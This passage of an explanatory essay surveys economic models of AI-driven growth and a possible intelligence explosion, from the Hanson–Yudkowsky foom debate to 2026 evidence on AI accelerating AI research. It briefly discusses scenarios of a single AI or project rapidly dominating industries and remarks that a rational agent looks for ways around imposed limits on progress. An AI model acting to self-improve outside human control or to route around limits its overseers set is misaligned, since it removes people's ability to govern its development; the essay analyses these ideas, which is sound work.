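(technology growth + a × population growth + c × fall in computer prices) ÷ (1 − k − c)

where a, k and c are the percentages by which output rises when labour, other capital or computers increase by 1 per cent. Hanson sets a to 0.25, k to 0.5 and c to 0.02. Technology improves by 1 per cent a year, population grows by 1.5 per cent, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 34.7 per cent a year. This gives 2.07 ÷ 0.48, or growth of 4.3 per cent a year. When machines can do human work, labour's 0.25 moves from a to c, which becomes 0.27. The result is 10.4 ÷ 0.23, or 45 per cent a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months.

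Wages fall along with computer prices, though people who own capital can still become richer. More recently, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek also concluded that machines able to do all the work of production would raise growth dramatically.

Hanson's machines have to be cheap and numerous, but not cleverer than a person. In the main model, technology (A) improves by 1 per cent a year however many minds there are. Hanson meant this assumption to be conservative. He told a reader that October that economists agreed less about how to model growth when technology responds to the economy. In a variant where technology improves with experience, shifting less than 0.01 from a to c shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months.

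In the most detailed version, Hanson gives each job a number for how much it depends on education or software, as opposed to raw labour or hardware. He says this number is roughly how important "intelligence" (his quotation marks) is for the job, so he uses the word for a property of jobs. In this version, a unit of software also costs as much as a unit of any other capital. By Romer's reasoning, though, a finished program is more like a design than a skill, because a second copy costs almost nothing.

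Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) define AI in a way that is closer to Yudkowsky's cross-domain optimization. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, they say it can mean "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". But they model it "as the latest form of automation", after electricity and engines, and ask how many tasks machines can take over.

### Intelligence as an input

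Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, do give intelligence a place of its own. One of them is an AI expert and the other an economist. They divide the economy into a physical sector, which acts on the world, and an intelligence sector, which makes those actions more effective. Each combines workers with its own kind of capital, and for the intelligence sector this is AI, which they measure as computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The outputs of the two sectors, P and I, then combine into total output:

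Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here τ (tau) is the weight on the physical sector, and ρ (rho) measures how easily one sector can replace the other. If τ is ½ and ρ is −1, this simplifies to

Y = 2PI ÷ (P + I)

If P stays at 1, output is 1 when I is 1, 1.5 when I is 3, 1.8 when I is 9 and 1.98 when I is 99. It never passes 2, however large I gets. When I is large, almost all the extra intelligence is wasted because there is too little equipment to use it on. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation.

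The ceiling depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. With their baseline values, τ = 0.2 and ρ = −0.67, it is about 11 instead of 2. If ρ is above zero, so that intelligence can easily replace physical inputs, there is no ceiling. They say there is no direct measurement of ρ, and use a value from studies of how easily American manufacturers substitute machines for workers.

They support saturation partly with evidence about clever people, such as a study which found that children with IQs above 140 did reasonably well in life but were not all very successful. Yudkowsky's objection to wage data applies to this evidence too. Their evidence about AI comes from early chatbots, which saved about 1.4 per cent of working time across all workers in one American survey from late 2024.

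Still, unlike Yudkowsky's post, the model makes a testable prediction. Under the model's baseline assumptions, automation can lower wages only if a growing share of people work in physical jobs, and economists can check whether that share is growing. The commenter who asked how intelligence would constrain anyone's expectations about economics wanted a prediction of this kind. But the model's "intelligence" is a quantity of computing and office work, not a measure of how well a mind thinks.

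Kording and Marinescu don't explicitly model innovation, which could raise the ceiling. Romer gives the example of iron oxide, which by 1990 people were putting on plastic tape to record films. A century earlier, they could make pictures with it only by using it as a pigment. A cleverer painter would soon have run into saturation, but the inventors of videotape found a different use for the material. The ceiling will hold if AI mostly helps people get more out of their existing equipment. It will rise if AI also invents new kinds of equipment, at a speed that depends on the idea production function and on whatever δ contains.

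## Does treating human minds as a constant mislead forecasts of AI?

The idea production function uses a constant, δ, to cover everything except the number of researchers and the stock of ideas. This does little harm while researchers stay much the same, as they have for as long as economists have had data, because human brains have hardly changed. In the foom debate, Yudkowsky turned the October argument about a definition into one about forecasting. He argued that because human brains have changed so little, past growth is a poor guide to a time when the researchers are machines that can improve themselves.

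### Chip designers on their own chips

Yudkowsky makes the argument most clearly in "Sustained Strong Recursion", a post of 5 December 2008 that is chapter 41 of his book with Hanson. It begins with a friend who earns $100,000 a year, buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. The friend's income rises once, to $100,500, and stays there. If someone instead holds $100,000 in bonds at 5 per cent and reinvests 80 per cent of the interest, their income from the bonds grows at a compound rate of 4 per cent a year. Yudkowsky counts only the second case as sustained feedback.

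Yudkowsky then applies this to Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, which he takes to happen every 18 months. Chip engineers already use computers to design faster chips, but he guesses that this feedback has only a small effect. If Intel's engineers had computers from ten years earlier, he estimates, the doubling would take 19 months, and with computers from ten years later it would take 17, because the engineers' brains would still run at the same speed.

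Now suppose that the engineers are uploads, software copies of human minds, and run on the chips they design. The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the next 18 months' worth of thinking takes 9 months, and the one after that 4.5:

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

The sum is correct if speed rises in jumps. In Yudkowsky's equations it rises smoothly, which shortens the total to 18 ÷ ln 2, or about 26 months. He didn't expect infinite speed, since physical limits would stop the process first.

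The sum is finite because every doubling is assumed to take the same amount of thinking. If each one took twice as much as the last, the engineers' added speed would only offset the added work, and every doubling would still take 18 calendar months. If each took one and a half times as much, the sum would be 72 months.

Real chips don't satisfy the assumption. Bloom and his co-authors found an 18-fold rise in chip researchers, which, spread over roughly 20 doublings, means about 15 per cent more research for each doubling. With this correction, the first three steps take 18, 10.4 and 6 months and the total is about 42 months, so progress still accelerates.

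However, it holds only if chip-making requires nothing but thinking. Yudkowsky assumed that robots and sensors would speed up along with the minds. If factories still took years to build, they would soon limit the pace of progress. The correction also treats a faster researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones, but Yudkowsky warned that speed, numbers and better design have different effects. A chimpanzee has about a quarter of a human's brain capacity, he wrote, but can't do in four years what a human does in one.

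Yudkowsky called the upload scenario unrealistic and thought it left out the interesting part, minds that are smarter and not just faster. The scenario still shows why a good fit to the past may be misleading. Moore's law could depend on calendar time or on the time engineers spend thinking. The two versions fit the data equally well while brains run at a constant speed, but they give very different forecasts for the uploads.

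### Hanson's tested abstractions

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. It plans to improve a set of tools, use them to make better ones, and continue in private until it can dominate most industries. Hanson wrote that tools often help improve other tools, but that these bursts of improvement usually run out quickly. No more than three in history have had a large and lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy.

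The nearest real case to UberTool that Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and its tools never made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern computers would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate among a large community of builders and users. Hanson asked why a small team of AIs should succeed where UberTool would not.

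Hanson also expected information leaks to limit the lead of any one AI project. Farming and industry had left a much smaller gap between winners and losers than earlier innovations had, and he thought this was mainly because competitors could learn more about what others were doing.

He based this on his rule from October that forecasters should start with abstractions that have already proved useful. New abstractions are easy to invent but hard to test on a future that hasn't happened. He also did not accept that economics stops being useful when the minds aren't human. The perfectly rational chooser of standard theory is, if anything, closer to an ideal AI than to a person.

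In another chapter, "Underconstrained Abstractions", Yudkowsky replies that testing an abstraction on history can't show what happens when something that was constant throughout that history changes. Economists have a similar warning, the Lucas critique, that a pattern observed under one policy, such as a link between inflation and unemployment, may not hold once the policy changes. Yudkowsky made this comparison himself in 2013.

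Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart failed because his team's tools, like bonds with a low return, helped too little to produce many further improvements. Engelbart's case is weak evidence about machine researchers because his tools did not change his team's brains. Hanson's point about small insights is harder to dismiss, since an AI would need those insights too and would have to produce them itself or copy them from others.

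Hanson also asked where weak feedback ends and strong feedback begins. He complained that Yudkowsky's model left out what even the simplest growth models include, and he correctly pointed out that Yudkowsky called one influence "tremendous" and another "fractional" without saying what separates them.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, put the question in terms closer to economics, asking what the returns on cognitive reinvestment are. Cognitive reinvestment means using the output of thinking to make the thinker more capable, for instance by finding better algorithms or buying more computers. The returns are the further improvements that each improvement makes possible.

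Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Its key number, k, was the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. If k is 0.9, 100 neutrons lead to 90, then 81, and the reaction dies out after a total of 1,000. If k is above 1, the number of neutrons keeps growing. In Fermi's reactor, k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

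How fast a chain reaction grows depends on timing as well as k. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out with a delay. If all of them had come out at once, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. Similarly, an AI that can rewrite its own software gets its returns sooner than one that has to wait for a new chip factory.

Yudkowsky describes three possibilities:

- With k well below 1, progress fizzles. If results grow only with the logarithm of effort, an AI that puts in 1,000 units of work gets back about 10 (log₂ 1,000), and reinvesting those 10 still gives it about 10.
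- With k slightly above 1, growth is steady, as in the world economy. AIs gradually raise the rate, but no single AI contributes more than a small part. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who hadn't confirmed it.
- With k far above 1 and quick returns, one AI improves rapidly.

Yudkowsky points out that evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits that this comparison is extremely simplified. It is also evidence about how hard it was for natural selection to improve brains, and programmers may find it easier or harder to improve software.

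Yudkowsky doesn't calculate k for AI in the paper. He treats the returns as an open problem and says that describing them looks more like economics than like physics or computer science. This moved him considerably closer to Hanson, since he had complained in October 2008 that production functions couldn't capture minds.

### When does growth speed up?

The idea production function can supply the dividing line that Hanson wanted. Suppose that AIs do all the research and A measures the quality of their software. Better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, so research effort L grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of L, and leaving out a constant, gives

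dA/dt = δ A^(λ + φ)

growth rate = δ A^(λ + φ − 1)

If λ + φ is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. If the sum is exactly 1, growth is steady. If it is below 1, software still improves, but ever more slowly.

Each doubling takes 2^(1 − λ − φ) times as long as the one before. In Yudkowsky's example of the chip designers, λ and φ are both 1, so each doubling takes half as long. If λ + φ is 1.2, each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time, and a process whose first doubling takes 18 months needs more than 11 years to reach infinity. If λ + φ is 0.8, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer.

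These formulas cover researchers who become faster or more numerous. Smarter researchers would also raise δ. If δ grows in proportion to A^θ, the condition becomes λ + φ + θ > 1. Yudkowsky cared most about θ, and the main estimates don't separate it from the other parameters.

Economists usually give the condition as a ratio, λ ÷ (1 − φ), which they call the returns to research effort. If φ is below 1, the ratio exceeds 1 exactly when the sum does. The ratio is roughly how many times software quality doubles when research effort doubles.

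*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes its ratio from a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues. They found a ratio of about 1.25 for several kinds of software, including computer vision and chess programs. That is high enough for growth to speed up, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the evidence as inconclusive.

One reason to doubt such estimates is that computing power grew rapidly during the period they cover. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that some gains credited to software may have needed the extra computing power. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of an algorithm that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones 4 times as efficient. Researchers who could never train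 larger models would gain less from such algorithms. Davidson thinks the effect on the estimates is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, but he asks the companies to publish the data.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and the simple condition assumes that extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if extra thinking can't do this, growth speeds up without limit only when φ alone exceeds 1. A fixed number of human researchers would then have been enough to produce such growth, which they find fairly implausible.

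One study used 27 yearly observations of four AI companies to estimate how easily computing and staff can replace each other. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the study measured how far the companies shifted from staff to computing. The elasticity of substitution is above 1 if one can easily replace the other. The study estimated it at 2.58, which makes an intelligence explosion more plausible.

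But experiments on larger models also take more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many experiments a company could run near the size of its best models, their estimate was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that more thinking achieves nothing without more experiments. Data from the same companies thus support opposite forecasts, depending on how one counts experiments.

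The data were poor too. Whitfill and Wu assumed that each company always spent a third as much on research computing as on training. A constant error in that ratio wouldn't affect the result, but a ratio that changed over time could invalidate both estimates.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds a limit that comes closer to Yudkowsky's distinction between more minds and better ones. Efficiency gains let more AIs run on the same computers, while capability gains let AIs take over research tasks that only humans could do before. In this model, the slower of these two kinds of progress determines how fast research capacity grows in the long run.

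Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure the whole loop from better algorithms to more capable AI to more research. Most of them are university economists, and Cunningham works at METR, which evaluates AI systems. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for an AI's overall abilities. By their calculation, progress sustains its own acceleration if a one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate the actual figure at about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and say it has been rising.

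They write that the full formula for research depends on "the returns to intelligence", which they consider poorly understood, but that a forecaster needs to know only the effect of a small increase in intelligence. This applies the marginal approach that Hanson recommended in October to minds that change. The approach doesn't require a definition of intelligence, but it works only while the index measures the abilities that matter for research.

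Even a real acceleration might be short. If software already runs at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its efficiency. Progress can also speed up on tasks that are easy to check, such as optimising code, without changing the rest of the economy much.

### Is AI labour or capital?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made a different criticism in August 2025. He argued that economics training gives people one set of intuitions about labour and another about capital, and that both fail for an AI that can do everything a person can. Firms can manufacture such an AI, as they can capital, but it can also start companies and invent things, as people can. When a human population grows, demand and production grow too, and many goods become cheaper as people gain experience making them. Byrnes expected the same of a growing population of AIs.

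Some economists agreed. One professor said that his colleagues typically assume, without stating it, that AI will always be a tool that people use. He proposed dividing inputs into physical work and information processing, whether people or machines do them, which is close to what Kording and Marinescu did.

Others replied that economics already has concepts for much of this, such as human capital and network effects, so Byrnes was complaining about some economists rather than about economics. Another critic thought the actual disagreement was over whether superintelligence is plausible within a decade or so, and that most academics in other fields doubt it too. Byrnes answered that people plan for the climate of 2050 and 2100, so anyone who really expected superintelligence within 50 years would already take it very seriously.

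Byrnes may well be right about habits of thought, but economists can use the models without those habits. Hanson counted machines as labour in 1998. An economist who does this still has to decide whether better machines only add to labour (L) or also change how productive it is.

### The pace of AI research in 2026

Much of the argument had to rely on imagined cases until AI began to do a substantial share of AI research. In November 2026 METR published an investigation of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's main finding was that the models' capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop it. Anthropic withheld much of the evidence from the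 public version, so outsiders can't check how METR reached that explanation.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to arrive two to three times as fast. If labour and computing contribute equally to finding them, labour would have to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, which raises the figure to perhaps ten. Cotra compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

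That closely resembles Yudkowsky's uploads, but the effect is much smaller. In his example, progress speeds up 64 times when the researchers do. In Cotra's calculation, ten times the labour only doubles the pace of progress, because the computers used for experiments don't also speed up. The tenfold figure depends on the assumed formula, though Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar figure of about 12.

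In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist responded to the METR report with a rival explanation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which reinforcement learning trains to work through problems at length. Anthropic's models did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* also dates the earlier acceleration to 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. If nostalgebraist is right, the episode looks more like competitors catching up by using the same methods, as in Hanson's account, than like an AI improving itself.

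In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts that AI has sped up research and now expects full automation sooner. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating without more computers. He thinks a doubling of speed rules out the strongest bottleneck theories he has seen economists endorse, but that a shortage of computing could still slow progress later.

A second set of evidence appeared the same month in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate from the results for 13 models that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. Unlike opinions about productivity, pretraining loss measures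 the models directly, but it doesn't identify the cause of the faster decline.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that needs no feedback. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this stage of training. When it solved the problem, two years of ordinary human research took effect at once, on computers that it hadn't been able to use fully before. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits a long delay. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve came from the way OpenAI measured it.

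Loss also doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Yudkowsky remarked of OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A forecaster could have predicted the whole curve correctly without knowing what the models would be able to do.

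In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pachocki had proposed that companies use loss to help set common limits on their progress. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Lorica reports that Anthropic warns a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the wait to find better ways to train models. Yudkowsky made the general point in 2013, when he wrote that a rational agent, unlike a heap of uranium, looks for a way around an obstacle. A forecast based on loss alone would miss progress that came from reinforcement learning.

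The next few generations of models should help show which explanation is right. A backlog of human research can arrive only once, so if gw is right, the fall in loss should slow again. If AI researchers caused the faster pace, it should continue, and it should increase further if the feedback is strong enough to overcome new ideas getting harder to find and a limited supply of computers.
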